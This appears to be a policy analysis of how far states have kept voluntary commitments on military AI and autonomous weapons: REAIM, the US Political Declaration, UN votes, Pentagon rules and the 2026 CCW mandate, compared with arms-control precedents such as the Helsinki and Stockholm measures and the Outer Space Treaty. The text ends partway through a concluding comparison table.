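| Document | States endorsing | States attending | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Over 50 or over 60, depending on the source | About 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Over 90 | Yes | No |
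| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, 40 by late February, 45 on the host's later list | 85 | No | No |

The three figures for 2026 come, in order of date, from Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), RSIS, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The 2023 attendance figure is an estimate from Courthouse News, which reported that 60 countries had joined the Call to Action and 20 others at the summit had not.

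The closing-day figure makes the decline look steeper than it was. The share of attending states giving their support fell from about three-quarters in The Hague to two-thirds in Seoul and just over half in A Coruña, assuming every country on the Spanish list was there.

China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action, although some pages leave this unclear. The confusion comes from a Reuters article in which Waldersee writes that around 60 nations "excluding China" endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits. That sentence merges two documents, of which China declined only the one from Seoul. In 2023, Reuters itself named China among the signatories of the Call to Action, as did Courthouse News from The Hague, and RSIS agrees. China also recommended at the time that states work through the UN. It has roughly followed that advice, staying out of the next two REAIM documents while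 supporting the UN resolution on the same subject.

Delegates in A Coruña explained other countries' hesitation better than that of the United States and China. Several told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing joint agreements. RSIS adds that Europeans had worried in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Washington and Beijing may see it that way, but that is a weak reason to refuse this text, which would not have required either army to give up any weapons.

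The Spanish list gives some support to the delegates' account. About two-thirds of its members are European, yet Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing. All four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, and Latvia and Lithuania had endorsed the US Political Declaration in 2023. The four may have been reluctant to sign something the United States had refused to sign. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed.

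RSIS treats endorsement as a measure of how far states would support limits on military AI, but part of the drop in endorsements probably reflects these transatlantic quarrels rather than weaker support for limits.

### The Political Declaration after its launch

The Political Declaration gained support quickly while American diplomats were promoting it. It had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023. Less than two weeks later, Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* put the number at 45. Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* specifies that these were foreign governments, which makes the total 46 with the United States. By March 2024 the number had reached 54, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the American law firm Akin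 Gump.

Neither China nor Russia is among the states that endorsed the Declaration, although some websites have reported otherwise. Russia is not on the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published that November, and Wang described China as "notably absent". Israel and Ukraine had not endorsed the Declaration either. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that both had stayed out because they were using AI in wars. That was a guess, and it looks doubtful for Ukraine, which endorsed the REAIM Pathways in 2026 during the same war.

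The totals also give every state the same weight. Iceland has endorsed both the Declaration and the Pathways, and it has no army.

On 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the Declaration's first plenary meeting. The endorsing states planned three working groups, with chairs from Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Austria is also one of the governments leading the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Three more of these governments, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, endorsed the Pathways two years later. Campaigners have complained that voluntary texts draw governments away from a treaty. These four were not drawn away, but they were also the governments least likely to be, so their example does not rule out an effect on others.

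The United States has since suspended its work on the Declaration, as Just Security reported. The working groups had four other chairs, but there is little public sign that any of them continued the work without the United States.

This suspension may be the closest thing to a breach on record. The endorsers promised to keep discussing military AI among themselves and to engage other countries. Those commitments are more definite than most of the ten measures, and a government that stops work on the Declaration is hardly keeping them. The Trump administration could reply that it never considered itself bound by Biden's endorsement, or that it has withdrawn. Because the Declaration has no procedure for withdrawing, other governments can't tell whether the United States has done so or is neglecting its promises.

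### Votes at the United Nations

Almost every state votes in the General Assembly, including those that REAIM never attracted. In 2024, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. The Assembly then adopted the text as resolution 79/239.

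A year later, the United States changed sides. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote on the second resolution, 80/58, as 167 to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Klare reported an earlier committee vote of 166 to 5. The successor text won 171 votes in committee in October 2026.

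Support for these resolutions grew while signatures on the REAIM documents fell, so governments probably have not lost interest in military AI as a subject. The growing support does not mean that more of them want limits, because a vote for talks requires even less of a defence ministry than the Pathways do.

The Assembly votes separately on autonomous weapons. Its 2025 resolution on them, which looked ahead to "future negotiations", passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained, although none of them had opposed the broader resolution on military AI. Türkiye has endorsed both the Political Declaration and the Pathways, so it has accepted voluntary rules on military AI without supporting a step towards binding ones. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported the 2026 text on autonomous weapons.

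The United States did not break a commitment by voting against resolution 80/58. The Declaration's endorsers had promised to support other efforts toward responsible military AI, but they did not have to support every one, and the administration argued that this one led toward centralised control. Still, the US reversal after one year and one election is useful evidence of how long a voluntary position lasts.

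### What the endorsers have published

In their commentary on measure A, Steene and Jenks wrote that endorsing the Declaration entails more than signing it, including work to ensure that a state's defence organisations adopt and implement the principles. The endorsers promised to release appropriate information about this work.

No endorser appears to have published a report explaining what it has done about each of the ten measures. Individual governments have published policies on military AI, and UNIDIR has collected many of them, but a policy may be older than the endorsement or unrelated to it. An outsider has no obvious way to find out whether Malawi or Montenegro, for example, has changed how it trains drone operators because of the Declaration.

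A missing report is not clearly a breach, since each government decides how much information is appropriate. But a state that has released nothing would have trouble claiming that it had kept the promise. A state would have no such trouble with the Call to Action. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023) describes the Call's supporters as underlining the need to put responsible use "higher on the political agenda", which a government has already done by signing.

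### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The United States is the endorser whose conduct is best documented. Its main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January of that year. According to Breaking Defense, the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

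The directive matches much of the Declaration, but it took effect three weeks before the State Department released the Declaration's first draft, so it isn't evidence that endorsing the Declaration changed anything.

The events of 2026 are a better test because they came after the promise and under a different president. On 5 June, Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. According to the memorandum text quoted by Senator Gallego's office, the update was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

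A week later, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The update was due by 3 September, and it remains unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

Even a much weaker directive might not breach the Declaration, because its wording leaves much to each state's judgment. For example, if the Pentagon cut the testing of a new armed drone from a year to six weeks, officials could say that better simulators had made the longer testing unnecessary.

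Funding for testing may matter as much as the wording of the rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. If Congress agreed, the testing rules could stay the same while fewer people were available to apply them.

The Pentagon wants many more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo issued two months later set its start date as 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and nominate its first permanent commander by 7 January. Under the memo, if Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary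 "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Creating this command doesn't conflict with the Declaration, which sets no limit on autonomous weapons. A single four-star headquarters might improve senior oversight, because someone would clearly be in charge. But its mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and a commander judged on speed and cost will have little reason to delay a weapon for more tests.

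Outsiders mostly can't tell whether the department follows its directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the rules. A published refusal to approve a weapon would be better evidence of restraint than the directive itself, but outsiders don't know how many weapons senior officials have reviewed or whether they have ever refused one.

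Official statements don't settle whether states have stood by what they endorsed. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites policies "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and attributes a similar rule to Directive 3000.09. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which, as Liang notes, has never had a clear definition. The directive also sets out a review for autonomous weapons, which would have little point if an operator had to approve every shot.

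The vocabulary makes these claims harder to assess. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. CSIS wants broader definitions that treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. This would include some decision support tools that a review of individual drones can miss.

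### What Congress wants to add

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stricter rules in its draft defence bill on 10 June. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses in a central repository.

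These last provisions closely resemble the call for audit trails and incident reports in paragraph 18 of the REAIM Pathways, which the Trump administration had declined to endorse four months earlier. American law could therefore require some of what the administration would not endorse, and in much firmer language. The committee drew largely on bills by American senators, and Liang does not link them to the summit, so REAIM should not be credited for the provisions.

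The draft would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Lima affirmation by the United States and China covers the same decision, so a ban in American law would turn the US side of that promise into a formal limit. No public evidence shows that either country has broken the affirmation, although a breach would probably stay secret. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

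Liang considered the bill's path through Congress uncertain. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The senators did not appear to be trying to stop autonomous weapons, since their draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI suppliers can set conditions on how armies use their models, and in early 2026 this led to a public dispute. On 9 January, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

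NSPM-11 extended this approach in June. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), agencies must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, and exemptions may last at most a year. Contracts must also bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for its position. A government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights. Generals also have good reason to worry about software that its maker could switch off during a battle. Insisting on "any lawful use" doesn't prove the Pentagon had a particular autonomous weapon in mind, because a buyer may object to any restriction on principle.

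The policy is compatible with the Declaration's promise to use AI lawfully. The Declaration also covers testing, training and safeguards that the law may not require, but the Pentagon can provide those itself without accepting the supplier's limits. Showing a breach would require further evidence, for example that an army had put a general-purpose model in charge of a weapon without testing it for that job.

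The dispute is harder to reconcile with the Call to Action. In point 23 of the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the supporters, including the United States, called on companies to "support and promote the responsible use of AI in the military domain". Three years later, the Pentagon took action against a company over safeguards on military use of AI. The Pentagon broke no promise, because point 23 applies only to companies. But its action might leave suppliers unsure how much responsibility it wants them to take.

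The dispute also revealed to the public some of what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, which an internal review would not have done. But suppliers who have seen what happened to Anthropic, and who could lose their contracts under NSPM-11, are now less likely to object publicly, which makes verification harder.

### AI in current wars

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that autonomous weapons, particularly drones, are spreading in the wars in Ukraine, the Palestinian territories, Lebanon and Iran, and in civil wars in Africa. News reports often use "autonomous weapons" loosely, and many of the drones in these wars have a human pilot. But armies clearly now use AI in combat, both in drones and in software that helps people find targets.

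Some of the states involved never endorsed any of these statements. Russia endorsed none of the REAIM documents and did not join the Political Declaration. Israel did not endorse the Call to Action and is on neither the State Department's 2023 list nor the Spanish one. If Israeli officers approved targets in Gaza with little thought because software had suggested them, they may have violated the law of armed conflict, but they did not break any commitment their government had made in those texts. The same is true of Russian drone operators who hunt civilians.

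The United States endorsed the Declaration and the first two REAIM documents, so reports linking its military AI to civilian deaths in Iran raise the question of whether it has complied with them. Suppose an American strike hits a clinic because targeting software relied on an old map. If the military had never tested the software, the United States would have broken measure I of the Declaration. If engineers had tested it for two days on maps of another country, critics would call that reckless, but the Pentagon could still call it appropriate. If the Pentagon released nothing about the testing, outsiders could not tell which had happened.

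The public evidence on American strikes is closest to the last case. It shows that the forces used AI and, in some reports, that civilians died, but not what testing, training or senior review came beforehand, which is what the Declaration covers. The lack of published detail is weak evidence of whether the measures were followed, because a ministry would probably keep the details secret either way.

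American doctrine may be moving toward a larger role for AI in choosing targets, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), which is based on a Bloomberg report about internal Pentagon documents. The account deserves some caution because it is second-hand and comes from a Russian site that receives state funding. If the account is accurate, the change would still fit the Declaration, which allows software to propose targets.

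The Call to Action gives armies even more leeway. In point 12, its supporters stress human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An officer who had only seconds to check each target could cite that clause in his defence. In point 8, they warn against adopting AI without enough testing, but also that adopting it too slowly may bring a military disadvantage, so a general could cite the point to justify either moving quickly or waiting.

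Ukraine is now the case to watch because it endorsed the Pathways while fighting a major war with drones. It was already using AI to help find targets before the first REAIM summit, when Courthouse News described a mobile app that used satellite imagery and other information to help front-line troops fire at Russian positions. Such a tool is consistent with paragraph 12 of the Pathways as long as soldiers still exercise their own judgement. A more useful question is whether Ukrainian units also keep the audit trails in paragraph 18. Several of the governments that arm Ukraine endorsed the same text and could ask, without waiting for a treaty, to see how it keeps those records.

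## Whether voluntary statements turn into binding or verified limits

If a government that arms Ukraine asked to see Ukraine's audit trails and Ukraine agreed, the two would be treating a loose recommendation as a rule. Governments have tightened voluntary commitments this way before, and the step-by-step case depends on their doing so reasonably often. Several older promises about weapons have had decades to become firmer. A promise can become legally binding or gain an agreed means of verification, and the two best-known successes each did only one of these.

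### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In September 1962 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that his country had no programme to place weapons of mass destruction in orbit. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that Moscow was ready to agree on a ban. On 17 October 1963 the Assembly adopted resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep such weapons out of orbit and off the Moon. That December the Assembly also declared broader principles for space, including that no country may claim the Moon as its territory.

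The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature a little over three years later, in January 1967, and its sentence on weapons nearly repeats the one in resolution 1884. The Assembly had called on states to "refrain from placing" the weapons in orbit, and the parties to the treaty "undertake not to place" them there. Diplomats had agreed on the limit in 1963, so the treaty mainly had to make it binding. This was easier because neither superpower had much use for bombs in orbit, since a missile in a silo is cheaper, more accurate and easier to control.

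The Outer Space Treaty hardly improved verification. Its parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but nobody has the right to inspect a satellite before launch. Earle Wheeler, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the chiefs were concerned about this and wanted better means of detection.

The Soviet Union soon tested the treaty's wording too, by developing a missile that put its payload into a low orbit and brought it down before it completed a full circuit. In November 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this did not violate the treaty, because the weapon would not complete an orbit and the tests had carried no nuclear warheads. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon to place in orbit. Russia denied this, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have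 reaffirmed the ban. Because of the treaty, other governments can say exactly which rule such a weapon would break, but they still have no inspectors to send.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, 35 European and North American states promised to give one another advance notice of large military exercises. Such notice helps neighbours tell whether an army massing near a border is training or about to attack. Neither this promise nor the Stockholm Document that replaced it in September 1986 was legally binding, but the Stockholm rules were much stricter.

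| Subject | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that need notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days, plus an entry in a calendar issued the previous November |
| Foreign observers | The host may invite them | The host must invite them if 17,000 troops take part |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 kilometres deep along the border | Everything west of the Urals |
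| Inspections | None | On request, with no right of refusal, up to three a year in each country |
| Very large exercises | No limit | None above 75,000 troops unless announced more than a year ahead |

Under the Helsinki rules, a country planning a 24,000-troop exercise to start on 1 September didn't have to tell anyone. The Stockholm rules required it to list the exercise by 15 November of the previous year, send full details by 21 July, and invite observers from every other participating state. If a neighbour still suspected the host of hiding something, it could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect by land, air or both.

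The numbers in the Final Act mattered even before anyone tightened them. In 1981 the Soviet Union gave notice of Zapad-81, an exercise with about 100,000 troops, but left out some of the required information, including the number of troops. The Reagan administration later formally reported the omission to Congress as a violation of a political commitment. It could not have made such a specific complaint if the Soviet Union had promised only to give "appropriate" notice.

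The Helsinki states also kept meeting, and in Madrid in 1983 they agreed on a mandate for the Stockholm talks. It required the new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and to cover the whole of Europe. Diplomats therefore arrived in Stockholm having already agreed to verification, although they disagreed for more than two years about what kind.

Soviet governments had long treated inspection as a form of spying, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted better relations with the West. In August 1986 he sent the chief of the Soviet general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its soil. American inspectors visited an exercise near Minsk a year later. It is unclear how much the Final Act contributed, since Gorbachev might have accepted inspections anyway. But negotiators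 had at least learned from ten years of notices and visits what to count and what an observer needed to see.

The participating states tightened the rules again in the 1990s, in what became the Vienna Document, and lowered the threshold for giving notice of an exercise to 9,000 troops. Russia later learnt to avoid the thresholds. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers, and NATO governments believed the true number was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces on its border. Russia did not answer, which was a useful warning, but it invaded less than two weeks later.

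### The nuclear cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. In July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. This was much faster than the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate.

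The White House avoided a treaty mainly because the Soviet Union was falling apart, with nuclear warheads spread across several of its republics, and it did not want to spend years arguing over inspection rules. Inspections would also have been very difficult, because tactical warheads are small and checking them would have meant opening storage bunkers that neither military had ever shown to the other.

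No verification followed, even though the two governments agreed on inspections for other weapons. Russia's conventional forces declined in the 1990s, which made its remaining tactical weapons more valuable to it. In 2004 an American assistant secretary of state, Stephen Rademaker, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its commitments. Moscow rejected the complaint, and nobody could settle the dispute because the two sides had never agreed on how many warheads Russia started with.

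The initiatives probably removed more nuclear weapons from service in a year than most treaties have. They show that a voluntary promise can change what armed forces do without becoming a limit that others can check. They are also the closest precedent for the Lima affirmation, since in both cases two presidents made parallel statements about nuclear weapons. But Bush and Gorbachev promised to move and destroy particular weapons, whereas Biden and Xi promised to continue what they said they were already doing.

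### The cyber norms of 2015

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, a state should not knowingly carry out or support a cyber operation that intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included those on Ukraine's grid, and Russia denied involvement.

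The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017. Since then every UN member has endorsed the norms, and in 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent forum to discuss them. The norms are still voluntary, and governments have created no body to decide whether a particular attack broke them.

Attribution is a bigger obstacle than wording. When a cyberattack cut power in western Ukraine, the outage was obvious, but working out who was responsible took much longer. Governments that know who carried out an attack are often reluctant to reveal how they know. The states with the best hackers also use them constantly, so a verified limit would restrict a capability they already have rather than one they might build later.

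The great powers' positions on cyber rules are almost the reverse of their positions on autonomous weapons. Russia has for years proposed a binding treaty on information security, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law and the voluntary norms. A government's view of treaties seems to depend a good deal on which countries would have to change their behaviour.

### Anti-satellite missile tests

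In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-launched missile. The test left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind, and more than thirty other governments have made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on every state to join them.

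The pledge meets the definition of a formal limit even though it is only a unilateral statement. It covers one kind of weapon and one act. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, and military and commercial radars track the debris, so a violation will be discovered within hours without anyone having to agree to an inspection.

The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests still allows a government to own the missiles, and to test one by firing it past a satellite without hitting it. A larger weakness is that China, India and Russia, the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, have not made the pledge. China and Russia voted against the Assembly's resolution, and India abstained. No country carried out a destructive test in the three years after the American announcement, but such tests were already rare, so this is only slight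 evidence that the pledge has restrained anyone.

### Autonomous weapons before November 2026

The CCW's parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. They then set up the group that has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In November 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which prohibits a weapon. The principles include that the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The parties struggled to agree even on general language. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session of the expert group at which Russia and the United States objected to treating human control as a critical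 issue for discussion.

The ICRC and campaigners wanted the CCW's five-yearly review conference in December 2021 to start treaty negotiations. The parties agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Stop Killer Robots complained that the resulting mandate, with ten days of meetings in 2022, was ambiguous and fell "shockingly short" of what was needed.

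The parties have now given the experts three similarly worded mandates (quoted in United Nations, 2022, 2025).

| Decision | The experts' task |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

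The verb in the experts' mandate changed from "elaborate" to "formulate" and back again, but what they were asked to produce became more definite each time. In 2021 it was possible measures, and five years later it was an instrument. This is some progress, though slower than the move from resolution 1884 to the Outer Space Treaty.

The 2023 mandate was the group's first to run for three years. It asked the experts to finish by the end of 2025 if they could, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. They finished on 4 September 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. The two delegations removed a requirement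 that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable". They also removed a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack, which would have come closest to a rule on decision support systems.

The GGE on LAWS did agree on what an autonomous weapon is, after failing to do so for years. Aurel Sari calls the result a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The group's December 2025 draft had described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components. Under that wording, a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station, for example, might help a missile battery, but it would not count because the battery can fire without it.

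The final version of the definition requires only that the components be "operating together". The experts' chair said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this, because modern armies link many sensors, computers and weapons in networks that change from one attack to the next. One drone may spot a vehicle, a computer far away may identify it, and whichever missile is nearest may hit it. Under the new wording, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. A sensor might count simply because it can feed information into such an attack, and lawyers might then have to review it as a weapon. Drafters would need to resolve this before the definition could support a limit, because a state cannot declare, count or give up a weapon without knowing which parts belong to it.

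### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

On 29 October, weeks before the 2026 review conference, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to move to negotiations on an instrument. Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine states abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports this vote and two competing timetables. Austria, Brazil and five other governments wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, meaning a new binding annex to the Convention, in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028 after 15 days of talks each year.

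The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a video message from António Guterres. He asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda the same day. Early in the week, a clear majority still backed a binding protocol by 2028, but Løvold shows that little of that proposal survived the closed sessions.

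| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The key words are in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol |
| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
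| Later still | The presumption is gone |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of legal force |
| 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Treaty supporters made nearly all of these concessions, hoping that Russia and the United States would join a consensus. Russia's delegation reportedly told the others that it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. If so, no text containing "negotiate" could have passed, and the majority gave up the word "protocol" during the night without getting anything lasting in return.

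The word "elaborate" weakens the mandate less than it seems to, because a mandate to elaborate a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee had produced a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the CCW's experts have to elaborate an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a code of conduct or another political declaration. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" matters at least as much, because the experts could now fulfil their mandate with a text that forbids nothing.

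They will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form, according to Jurist. The parties will then decide by consensus, so the United States and Russia will each be able to block the text from becoming binding.

### The Swiss defence and its critics

Switzerland chaired the conference and made the best case for its result. In a statement quoted in Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), its foreign ministry called the decision a significant step forward and proof that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions. The ministry acknowledged that most states had wanted a mandate for a binding instrument, but said the consensus rule had made this unattainable for now. It also accepted that the main work, finishing the instrument, remained to be done.

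The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that he expects the talks to establish which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which ones states can regulate instead. Treaty advocates favour this two-tier approach, but the mandate does not require it.

Critics fault the same text for what it leaves out. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, the advocacy group where Løvold works, told the Associated Press the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Before the conference,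 Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate without a specified outcome as a waste of resources. By that standard, the governments that support a treaty should have refused the final text, but none blocked it.

On balance, the critics have the better argument about the CCW mandate. The Swiss are right that a refusal would have left the group with nothing to do, and that military powers that opposed a treaty have now committed to help draft something. But the diplomats in Madrid in 1983 also worked by consensus, and they agreed that the next set of rules must be verifiable and militarily significant, even though the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner a week before their meeting closed. The CCW mandate sets neither condition. If the experts' first full draft in 2027 contains a prohibition that goes beyond existing law and Russia does not strike it out,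 the Swiss view will look much stronger.

### Routes outside the CCW

The CCW last produced a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars. Governments frustrated with it have twice negotiated treaties outside it. After the CCW's parties agreed only to tighter rules on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions. In February 2007, 46 governments declared that they would conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December.

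The voluntary Oslo declaration became a binding limit in under two years. Its signatories had promised to negotiate a treaty on a particular kind of weapon by a particular date. The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents contain no comparable commitment.

After the 2021 review conference, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, compared autonomous weapons to mines and cluster munitions. A majority wanted new law, but the consensus rule blocked it. Løvold concluded after the 2026 conference that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now act elsewhere. But mines and cluster munitions had been killing and maiming civilians for decades when the campaigns to ban them succeeded, and many armies had come to doubt that they were worth keeping. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are new, and most armies want more of them.

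The General Assembly could keep more states involved, since it can start negotiations and adopt a treaty by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a conference on the arms trade. A few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, and the Arms Trade Treaty came into force at the end of 2014. On autonomous weapons the Assembly has so far held only informal consultations in New York, where the Red Cross president repeated her call for binding rules in May 2025 (Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*). The 163 states that voted in October 2026 for talks within the CCW may not all support a treaty negotiated in the Assembly, because in the CCW a government that secretly prefers failure can count on another state to block agreement. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters, but some of them are only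 open to negotiating a binding instrument.

Supporters can also use the CCW's procedure for calling a negotiating conference by majority vote, though opponents would probably claim a veto over whatever it produced. Most governments that want a treaty seem likely to give the new mandate at least a year before trying another forum, because leaving immediately would let Russia and the United States say that the majority had abandoned the process it had asked for.

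### What separates the cases

The table sets out how the main cases differ.

| Case | Was the promised act definite? | Could others see a breach? | Did the strongest states want a limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
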